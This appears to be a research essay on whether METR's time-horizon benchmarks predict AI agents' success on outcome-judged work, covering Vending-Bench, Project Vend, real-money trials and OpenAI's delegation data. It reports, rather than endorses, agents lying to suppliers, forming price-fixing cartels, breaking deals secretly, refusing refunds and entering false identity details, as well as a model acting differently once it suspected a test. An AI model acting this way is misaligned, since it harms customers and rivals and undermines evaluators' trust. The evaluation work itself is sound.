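None of this casts doubt on the growth on METR's tasks, but these checks concern only the arithmetic. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that the tasks represent real work, so they leave open whether success on them carries over to anything else.

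### What the original tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task. No task involves other autonomous agents. Few require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly, and very few punish a single mistake. The environment typically doesn't change much unless the agent changes it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* uses this list to argue that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic.

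Realism is different from footprint, but three of the five properties keep the footprint small. If a program in the workspace grades the result, the agent doesn't have to satisfy a customer or colleague. If no rival or partner is involved, nobody can undo the agent's work or act before it does. If nothing changes by itself, an answer that was right at the start of the task will still be right at the end.

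Scarce resources and harsh penalties make a task harder without making its success depend on more of the world. A crossword clue is harder to solve with one guess than with many, but the answer depends on the same grid either way. METR says it avoided unforgiving tasks partly to save money, since it also had to pay for people's attempts. Scarcity still gives an agent a reason to want more computing power.

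In one of the eight-hour research problems, the agent has to turn GPT-2 into an effective chatbot. A company with that goal would depend on whether people liked talking to the chatbot. In METR's version, the score comes from Llama-3 8B, a small language model that compares the chatbot's answers with those of two other versions of GPT-2. The task's footprint stays narrow because the score depends on a fixed model instead of people's reactions. This resembles the proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a system for predicted clicks instead of real ones.

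Tasks that use the internet don't necessarily have a wide footprint either. Some of METR's short tasks ask for a fact from Wikipedia. Wikipedia affects which answer the agent gives, but the grade then depends on whether that answer matches the answer key.

A task with a small footprint gives the agent less to interfere with, but the footprint of every one of these tasks includes the scoring program. An agent may find it easier to exploit the scoring than to do the work, so METR searches each batch of runs for signs of such cheating. Several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

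### The messiness test

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than real work, so they tried to measure how much this mattered. They scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes. If agents were improving only on the tidiest tasks, the trend would be a poor guide to how well they could do messier work.

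Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their success rates rose at similar speeds on both. Progress on the messier tasks showed no sign of levelling off.

The individual runs suggest some reasons for the lower scores. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden mathematical function, and each test of a guess was costly. Agents also tended to look for information only after they ran into trouble. In a task with an unfamiliar programming interface, they usually guessed at the commands and read the instructions only after an error, although the task description gave the location of the instructions. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and today's may well do better.

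The hidden function task, for example, is messy but has a tiny footprint. Agents struggle with it because they get little feedback, but success depends on one formula that never changes. A wide range of messiness scores therefore doesn't imply a wide range of footprints, and tasks may fall in the messier group because of features unrelated to the outside world.

Even the messiest tasks in the suite had automatic scoring, and none involved other autonomous agents. If AI agents improved equally fast on the messier and less messy tasks, that would suggest these kinds of messiness don't slow progress, but it wouldn't show how agents handle tasks that involve other agents or can't be scored automatically.

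The missing outcome-judged tasks could matter a lot, depending on how fast agents improve at them. If agents' horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of their horizon on tidy ones, and both double every four months, the messy horizon stays eight months behind, which is not much of a barrier. But if the horizon on outcome-judged tasks starts with the same handicap and doubles only once a year, the gap widens from a factor of 4 to a factor of 64 over two years, because the tidy horizon grows 64-fold and the other grows fourfold. Kwa and colleagues' result favours equal growth rates for messy tasks inside their suite. It can't show whether the same is true of outcome-judged tasks, because the suite contains none.

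METR has since looked at other fields and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the measure may not work at all, because a horizon in hours means little if the time a person needs hardly predicts whether an agent will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian point to follow-up work by METR in which human time was a poor predictor of whether AI could understand videos, and to research by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

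### When a person has to accept the work

Kwa and colleagues also ran a small test that went slightly beyond the closed workspace. They gave three models real problems from METR's own code that staff had needed to fix anyway. The people who maintained the code reviewed each solution as if a colleague had submitted it, so the problems didn't need an automatic check. A solution scored 1 if they could use it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

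Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on these tasks. A maintainer took 5 minutes to fix a program that crashed because a folder for its charts didn't exist, and a contractor took 81. Adding simple comments to ten Python files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. The models never fully completed the commenting task in 30 runs.

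The models did roughly as well as METR's curves predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times. METR's hours therefore reflect how long a task takes a capable newcomer. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an experienced employee's full day of work, and might manage only a small part of it.

Some of what makes the maintainers faster is outside the task's footprint. A maintainer remembers similar bugs and knows where to look, but a newcomer who wrote the same fix would get the same score. A maintainer also knows the organisation's priorities, but these can change the verdict. A quick patch may be fine the day before a deadline and unacceptable a month later, even though tests in the workspace would pass it both times.

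When several maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors. The maintainers seem to have shared a fairly definite standard, even though no program could apply it.

Evidence from a larger set of code changes suggests that this standard makes a big difference. SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of real problems from large open-source projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. It includes only problems that are well specified and that a program can check. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

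Maintainers also send back work by human programmers, so a 50% rejection rate partly reflects how reviewing normally works, and many rejected changes might need only small repairs. Even so, that rate would greatly change an agent's time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length from the agent with an eight-hour horizon and a *β* of 1, its chance of acceptance would be half of 8/(8 + *t*). That is below 50% however short the task is, so the agent would no longer have a 50% horizon. The task length at which it succeeds one time in five would fall from 32 hours to 12.

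The work in this example is the same, but its footprint is slightly larger because it now includes one or two reviewers and their project's conventions. METR reports that in other follow-up work, agents also performed substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Agents may learn these conventions fairly easily, since they can read the code and past reviews. Still, if such a small step beyond the automatic check lowers performance this much, progress on closed tasks is a poor basis for predicting success on work that involves thousands of customers.

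### The tasks METR added in November 2026

METR's November update added longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. The longer tasks extend the trend to a working week, but the measurements are weaker because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same problem would be very expensive, and some of the experts would fail. ErnestScribbler's warning about the human times therefore applies more strongly to these tasks than to the original ones.

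Making these tasks longer or more expensive does not by itself widen their footprint. METR's judgement of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. The original NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Each attempt uses expensive processors, so an agent that wastes its runs will do badly. But a clock and a test on fixed text are enough to check whether it succeeded.

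The open-ended tasks differ more from the original suite. They test judgement in areas that matter for automating AI research, and the agent can't quickly check whether it is on the right track. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task is hard to grade because somebody has to decide what a good score is even though philosophers disagree, but its causal footprint is probably narrow. If METR compares the model's scores with expert scores it collected earlier, nothing that happens after the model answers can change the result, and the model doesn't have to persuade anyone.

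In the other task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can clear the bar without being one that METR's researchers would use.

Designing evaluations does widen the footprint, because people judge the design after the agent has finished. The same design might get a higher score from staff with a different research agenda, or a lower one if a colleague had proposed something similar the week before. An agent that cared about the score would also benefit from knowing what the staff like and making its design sound convincing. But the footprint still includes only a few people's opinion of a document, much as it would for the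 advertising campaign if the campaign were judged only by a manager's approval.

METR could judge the same task by results, counting an evaluation as good if it reveals something true about models that don't exist yet and developers or governments go on to use it. Success would then depend on how those models turned out, whether their makers allowed the testing, and whether anyone acted on the findings. The agent would do the same work, but the task would have a far wider causal footprint and an outcome delay of months or years.

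The two judgement tasks clearly share a lack of fast, reliable feedback, which would make them hard to train on as well as hard to grade. That would explain the models' weak results regardless of how wide the tasks' footprints are. The results could also mean that agents are worse at goals with wide footprints, but models fell short on the philosophical arguments task too, and its footprint is probably about as small as a coding test's. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, and people also disagree about how to interpret that gap.

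There are also too few judgement tasks to show a trend. METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects that a trend will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify. It would be even harder to establish for tasks judged by their outcomes, because someone has to wait for the outcome. If horizons on closed tasks keep doubling every 3.6 months, the newest agents would have horizons ten times as long as the tested agents' by the time a benchmark with a one-year outcome delay produced its first scores.

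## Experiments with agents judged by outcomes

Experimenters can avoid waiting a year for an agent's score by simulating the year, or by giving the agent a real shop for a short trial. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, has done both. IntuitionLabs describes the startup's mission as building "the Safe Autonomous Organization", a business that AI agents run with no humans in the loop. In Andon Labs's experiments, an agent gets a goal, nearly always to make money, and has to work out how to achieve it.

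These experiments can help show whether agents with longer time horizons also do better when only the result counts. They can also help show whether agents judged only by results start to act on more of the world, including suppliers, rivals, customers and rules.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, emails them orders, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. The machine costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year, which is more than the agent starts with. If the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. A simulator calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several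 runs.

A run of the benchmark takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens, nearly all of them on easy decisions, so the benchmark tests consistency more than the ability to make hard decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the paper on the original version, reports that every model had some runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. The failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filling up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the cause.

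Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of other agent systems, where the mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. An agent that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived can make many sensible decisions based on that belief.

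The second version is harsher. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods, deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, but they are also good at getting low prices, so the score now reflects bargaining skill as well as the ability to keep working over a long period.

Vending-Bench is a closed task that imitates an outcome-judged one. Inside the simulation, success depends on customers, suppliers and the weather, but the customers are formulas and a program reads the balance. The results are therefore much better evidence of how an agent behaves when told that only the result counts than of whether it could sell anything to real people.

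### Earnings and time horizons

Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, according to Futurism. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that by mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra $15,515.

The best score had roughly doubled in nine months, while a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost sixfold in that time. Andon Labs also fits a straight line to the record scores, rising by $822 a month, whereas METR's time horizons grow exponentially.

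These results don't show that agents improve more slowly at running businesses, because dollars and hours are different scales and one machine can only sell so many drinks. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would take in $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 a year. *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this figure as what a strong human strategy could reach. Gemini 4 Carbon earned about a quarter of that. No one has published a human completion time for the year's work, so it can't be placed on METR's scale.

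The ranking of the models is more informative than the slope. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's index of general capability, as Hong notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), yet Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, with $9,628. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 made by the older Opus 5. General capability clearly helps, since the models of 2026 earn far more than those of 2025, but it poorly predicts which recent models earn most.

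Fable 5.2 did poorly partly because it thought it was being tested. According to 新智元, it remembered the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a set price sensitivity and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and took customer complaints for test questions. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score, and its memory was also poor. Still, a model that recalls the simulator's formulas is partly playing against the simulator, so its earnings are weaker evidence of how it would run a real shop.

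### Dealings with suppliers and rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. This adds rivals to the causal footprint, while the task still lasts a year and is scored the same way. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models in both settings.

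| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with rivals | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

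The rivals reduced the three models' balances by 12% to 27%. Some loss was inevitable because the machines compete for the same customers, so the drop doesn't show that the agents handle rivals badly.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Some of the lies that met this standard were elaborate. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and sent them to a new supplier as its old distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused, and the second supplier matched it.

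Agents also tried to control their rivals' prices. In a simulated round in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would compete, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were paying $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 to undercut them, as Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report.

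Opus 5 moved into wholesaling without being asked and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site. It also dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week, while both of Kimi's competitors undercut it. Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi.

Claude Fable 5 had come up with a similar scheme in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it planning to supply a competitor to lock him "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that wide would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

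These are the clearest examples of agents steering other parties to get a result. Rivals' prices affect the final balance, so they were part of the causal footprint from the start, and the agents found ways to influence them. This fits the view that the incentive to steer others comes from how a task is judged.

Much of this behavior was a response to the instructions, though. In the Vending-Bench 2 prompt, the agent is told that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance after a year and will get no help. A person given similar instructions before a board game would probably bluff too. The agents often knew they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. But it also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered it under the name "market stabilization".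 It refused when Andon Labs tried to make it commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, isn't reassured that the models know they are in a simulation. According to TechFeed, he says nobody has established whether they can separate simulation from reality as reliably as people separate video games from life. Five days before the July results came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be right, since a model may behave well in a standard audit and badly when it is scored only on money.

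The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same goal behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it has the second-highest score on the November leaderboard. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, never took part in one. Fable 5, the model most eager to collude in its round, finished behind Opus 4.8 and also behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude. A task judged by outcomes gives an agent reasons to manipulate others, but models vary a lot in how far they act on those reasons, and those that did act on them didn't reliably make more money.

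### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, run with Andon Labs, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop served real customers, and the agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Mischievous employees talked it into selling items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. According to Anthropic, it also claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer.

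According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, although its staff regularly stepped in. Here too, the agents kept putting customers' happiness ahead of profit. One offered customers credits for its happy-hour price, which amounted to borrowing from them on terrible terms.

For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a newer model and made other changes, including adding an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to set business goals and approve strategies. The shop became profitable and weeks of negative margins mostly ended, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. But because the model and the organisation changed together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from a more capable model, and the shop might have done almost as well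 with the old model and a stricter boss.

The profits also did not mean that the agents could withstand determined customers. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

In these shops, customers influenced the agent much more than it influenced them, the reverse of what people fear about power-seeking. The agent's success depended on these customers, who could talk to it. A wide causal footprint brings in many people with goals of their own. An agent that is bad at resisting them will fail, and one trained to succeed would have to learn to resist pressure and perhaps to apply some. By contrast, the simulated suppliers and rivals in Vending-Bench fell for quite simple tricks.

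Andon Labs has since given agents larger premises to run. In spring 2026 it signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over the operation. Business was good two weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A Slashdot headline in September described a San Francisco shop under AI management as having no customers, nothing useful on its shelves and fast-growing losses. Each case is a single shop, and an AI-run café attracts curious visitors that an ordinary café doesn't.

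In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 of real money per business. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the businesses were not allowed to send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell a product that people couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

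All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten all three models. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away customers who were willing to pay because it read the delivery rule strictly.

Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly reports that builders need for energy permits and funeral programmes printed the same day. It lost $203 per business because it spent so much on adverts. The funeral business took $338 from two customers and still lost $503. All the sales came through Google Ads, where 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending, Fable's five businesses would have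 taken about $1,640 and lost around $70 in total. This supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to breaking even, though Fable's costs leave out computing power, which would make the losses larger.

Hardly any agents in this test behaved like those that formed cartels in the Arena. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". The rules were stricter than in the simulations and the businesses were real, either of which may explain the better conduct. The agents also had only three days to turn a profit, which gave them little reason to build a large wholesale business.

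### Charity drives and trading accounts

Agents have also been judged by outcomes outside business. In the AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, several models each get a computer, share a group chat and pursue a goal in public. Their first goal was to pick a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Four agents raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. Viewers could watch them live and talk to them in the chat, so some people probably donated because the experiment interested them.

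Later that year the agents had to organise an event for 100 people. They got about two dozen to a park in San Francisco, after losing hours to a mailing list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. In another round they ran competing online merchandise shops. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro decided that the software was broken, though the mistakes were often its own, and published a plea for help as a "trapped AI". People stepped in to encourage it. The agents constantly contacted strangers by email and on social media, but mostly they struggled to use web pages and to know what was true. Today's models make fewer mistakes of that kind than these 2025 models did.

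An agent trading in live markets can have a wide causal footprint but little chance to steer it. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the research company Nof1 held in October and November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency futures for 17 days with $10,000 of real money. Each received the same market data and chose its own trades. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished about 22% up and a DeepSeek model about 5% up. The four American models lost between 31% and 63%. GPT-5 lost the most, although METR had estimated its time horizon to be among the longest of any model then available.

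The footprint in this contest was wider than any vending machine's, but a $10,000 account can't move the price of bitcoin. The agents therefore had almost nothing to influence, and they formed no cartels and made no false promises.

It is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose an account's value typically swings by 100% over a year, which is modest for futures bought with borrowed money. Over 17 days, luck alone would typically move it by about 100% × √(17/365), or 22%, which is what the winner gained. Separating skill from luck would take many such contests, or a much longer one.

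### A matched comparison

None of these experiments can show that judging agents by outcomes caused their behavior, because none includes a closed task of the same length for comparison. An agent that lies to suppliers on Vending-Bench may do so because it is scored only on its balance, because it drifts over the long year, because it has an email account, or because it thinks the situation isn't real. METR's coding agents differ from Andon Labs' shopkeeping agents in all of these ways, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the cause either.

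An easy first step would be to run Vending-Bench twice with the same year, suppliers, tools and customers. Half the agents would be told that they will be judged on their final balance. The other half would be told that they will be judged on a checklist: the machine is never empty, the fee is always paid and every complaint is answered within a day. Suppliers would still matter in the checklist version, since agents must keep the machine stocked, but customers' spending would matter much less, and a rival's prices hardly at all. If the agents judged by the checklist fixed prices as often as the others, the scoring rule wouldn't be the reason for the price-fixing.

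A fuller version would use real work of several lengths. The budgeting app's advertising campaign could come in sizes that take a marketer one, eight and forty hours. Every agent would get the same brief, the same advertising account and the same permissions, and chance would decide which of three rules it is judged by:

- A fixed checklist, applied as soon as the agent stops.
- The number of sign-ups that a separately trained model predicts, much like the predicted clicks that Everitt and colleagues proposed.
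- The number of real sign-ups after 90 days.

The experimenters would count how many outside parties each agent tries to influence, such as customers, reviewers, rival firms and the advertising platform. They could then fit

*W* = *α* + *β* log₂ *t* + *γJ* + *δJ* log₂ *t*

where *W* is that count, *t* is the task length in hours, and *J* is 1 if real sign-ups decide and 0 if the checklist does. The coefficient *β* is how many more parties an agent acts on each time a checklist task doubles in length. The effect of the judging rule on a one-hour task is *γ*, and *δ* is how much that effect grows with each doubling.

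If longer tasks by themselves lead agents to act on more parties, *β* will be clearly above zero. If the judging rule is responsible instead, *β* will be close to zero and *γ* or *δ* will be positive. With *β* = 0, *γ* = 1 and *δ* = 1, for example, an agent judged by real sign-ups would act on one more party than an agent judged by the checklist in the one-hour campaign, and on four more in the eight-hour campaign. An agent judged by the checklist would act on no more parties in a longer campaign than in a shorter one, so longer tasks would widen influence only when agents are judged by outcomes.

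An agent judged by predicted sign-ups tries to get a high score, but what real customers do can't change that score. If it bothers as many people as the agent judged by real sign-ups, the cause is probably the pursuit of a high score rather than dependence on the outside world.

Counting contacts wouldn't show what the agent is aiming for, so halfway through, the experimenters could change something outside the workspace, such as a rival app's price. An agent aiming for sign-ups should then revise its campaign, while one aiming for a tidy file would have no reason to. People should do the same tasks under the same rules, partly because salespeople on commission also mislead people, and partly because only a human comparison would show whether agents fall further behind humans when judged by outcomes. Each campaign would need to run in several similar cities, so that one local news story doesn't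 determine the result.

Such a study would need many more runs than Andon Labs' dozen per model. If misconduct rose from a third of runs to three quarters, about 22 runs under each rule would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 runs under each rule. On Vending-Bench, a simulated year costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 400 runs of the simple checklist comparison would cost about $42,000 with Sol and $324,000 with Astra.

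## Agents in daily use

AI companies have records of agents doing millions of real tasks. These records show what people ask agents to do and how much they leave to the agents. They can't isolate causes as a matched comparison would, because nobody assigned the tasks at random or varied the rule for judging them. OpenAI has published figures on the length of the tasks that agents finish for its own researchers. Anthropic has published figures on how long its agents run and, separately, on how often their actions are irreversible.

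### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the work the company's researchers delegate to them. In October, agents working without human help finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

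These hours are OpenAI's estimates of task length, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) describes how the company first measured success. An AI classifier judged each task's outcome, and OpenAI used the estimated human time as a proxy for difficulty. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and plotted a success rate only when it had at least 50 sessions from at least 50 people. The November comparison uses an updated method.

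Leaving out uncertain outcomes can substantially change the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The omission also affects which tasks count. The record soon shows whether a broken script runs after an agent repairs it, but people may need months to find out whether an agent's suggested research direction was any good. The September figures therefore probably lean towards closed tasks, even though they come from real work.

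The trend may also reflect what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine repairs and 10% of new designs throughout. If repairs make up 26% of delegated tasks in March, the overall rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at, and repairs make up 72% of tasks by October, the rate is 46%, which would reproduce OpenAI's doubling without any improvement in the agents.

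The bias could also go the other way, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The agents improved a lot on METR's fixed tasks over the same months, so they probably improved at this work too, but OpenAI's figures can't show by how much.

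Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as agents failing 75% of the time. This overstates the failure rate, because the 75% includes tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that succeeded without help would correspond to an overall success rate of over 70%.

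The gap between 79% and 25% doesn't clearly follow the width of the footprint. Someone watching a training run has to handle unplanned events, while serving code may be checked by little more than tests for speed and correct output. If a wider footprint were the main source of difficulty, the monitoring tasks should have been the harder ones, but they may simply have been shorter or easier.

OpenAI also tracks total agent runtime. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October this had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours, which a researcher could reach with four agents running for more than 11 hours each or with about 550 five-minute runs. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Total runtime can therefore rise sharply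 while the length of each run stays the same.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Success rates like these look poor next to METR's time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the two at 80% success. For the same models, the horizons he infers from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models from any company on 1 September, he infers a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

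Naam argues that forecasts of AI doing year-long tasks by next year are badly wrong, and that the gap between these forecasts and real work is growing. Naam thinks this is partly because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark, which are more clear-cut than ordinary work.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If typical tasks in the two bands take three and six hours, METR's formula gives these horizons:

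| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The October figure of 17 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. It had hardly changed since March, which supports Naam's claim about a growing gap. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months reported for benchmarks. Whether real work is falling far behind benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the success rate used.

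The 80% figures are especially doubtful. The formula has two unknowns and was fitted to only two success rates, which leaves no data to check the fit, and 17 minutes is far below the shortest tasks in either band. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, a change of a few percentage points in the success rate could move an 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

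Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks, might not be the ideal measure. Naam converts ECI scores into METR horizons, so the benchmark side of the comparison is partly an estimate. The conversion adds error, but probably not enough to explain a factor of 33. For comparison, ErnestScribbler allowed a factor of 2.3 for errors in METR's human timings.

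Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain some of the difference between the ratios of 133 and 33, because the larger ratio uses the best models from any company. It can't explain the ratio of 33 itself, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own results.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some of what researchers delegate can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts, so its tasks are usually known to be possible. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks of every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a *β* of 1, its 80% horizon would be a quarter as long as it would be if every task were possible. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent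 would only just reach 80%, and any real agent would have no 80% horizon.

METR and OpenAI may also count task hours differently. METR's horizons are based on how long capable newcomers take, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the company's code, a task it rates at one hour could be 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. Combined with a 15% share of impossible tasks, this difference would shrink the internal horizon by a factor of 20 to 72, a range that includes Naam's 33.

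A comparison at 50% success would be fairer, because impossible tasks affect it less. If GPT-6 Astra's working week on METR's tasks is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 17 times as long as the 2 hours 21 minutes estimated above. That gap is still large, but the difference between newcomers and experienced staff could account for it.

The comparison therefore isn't direct, and it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its models. It also provides little evidence about footprints, since most of the delegated work apparently concerns OpenAI's own code and experiments.

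### How long Claude Code runs

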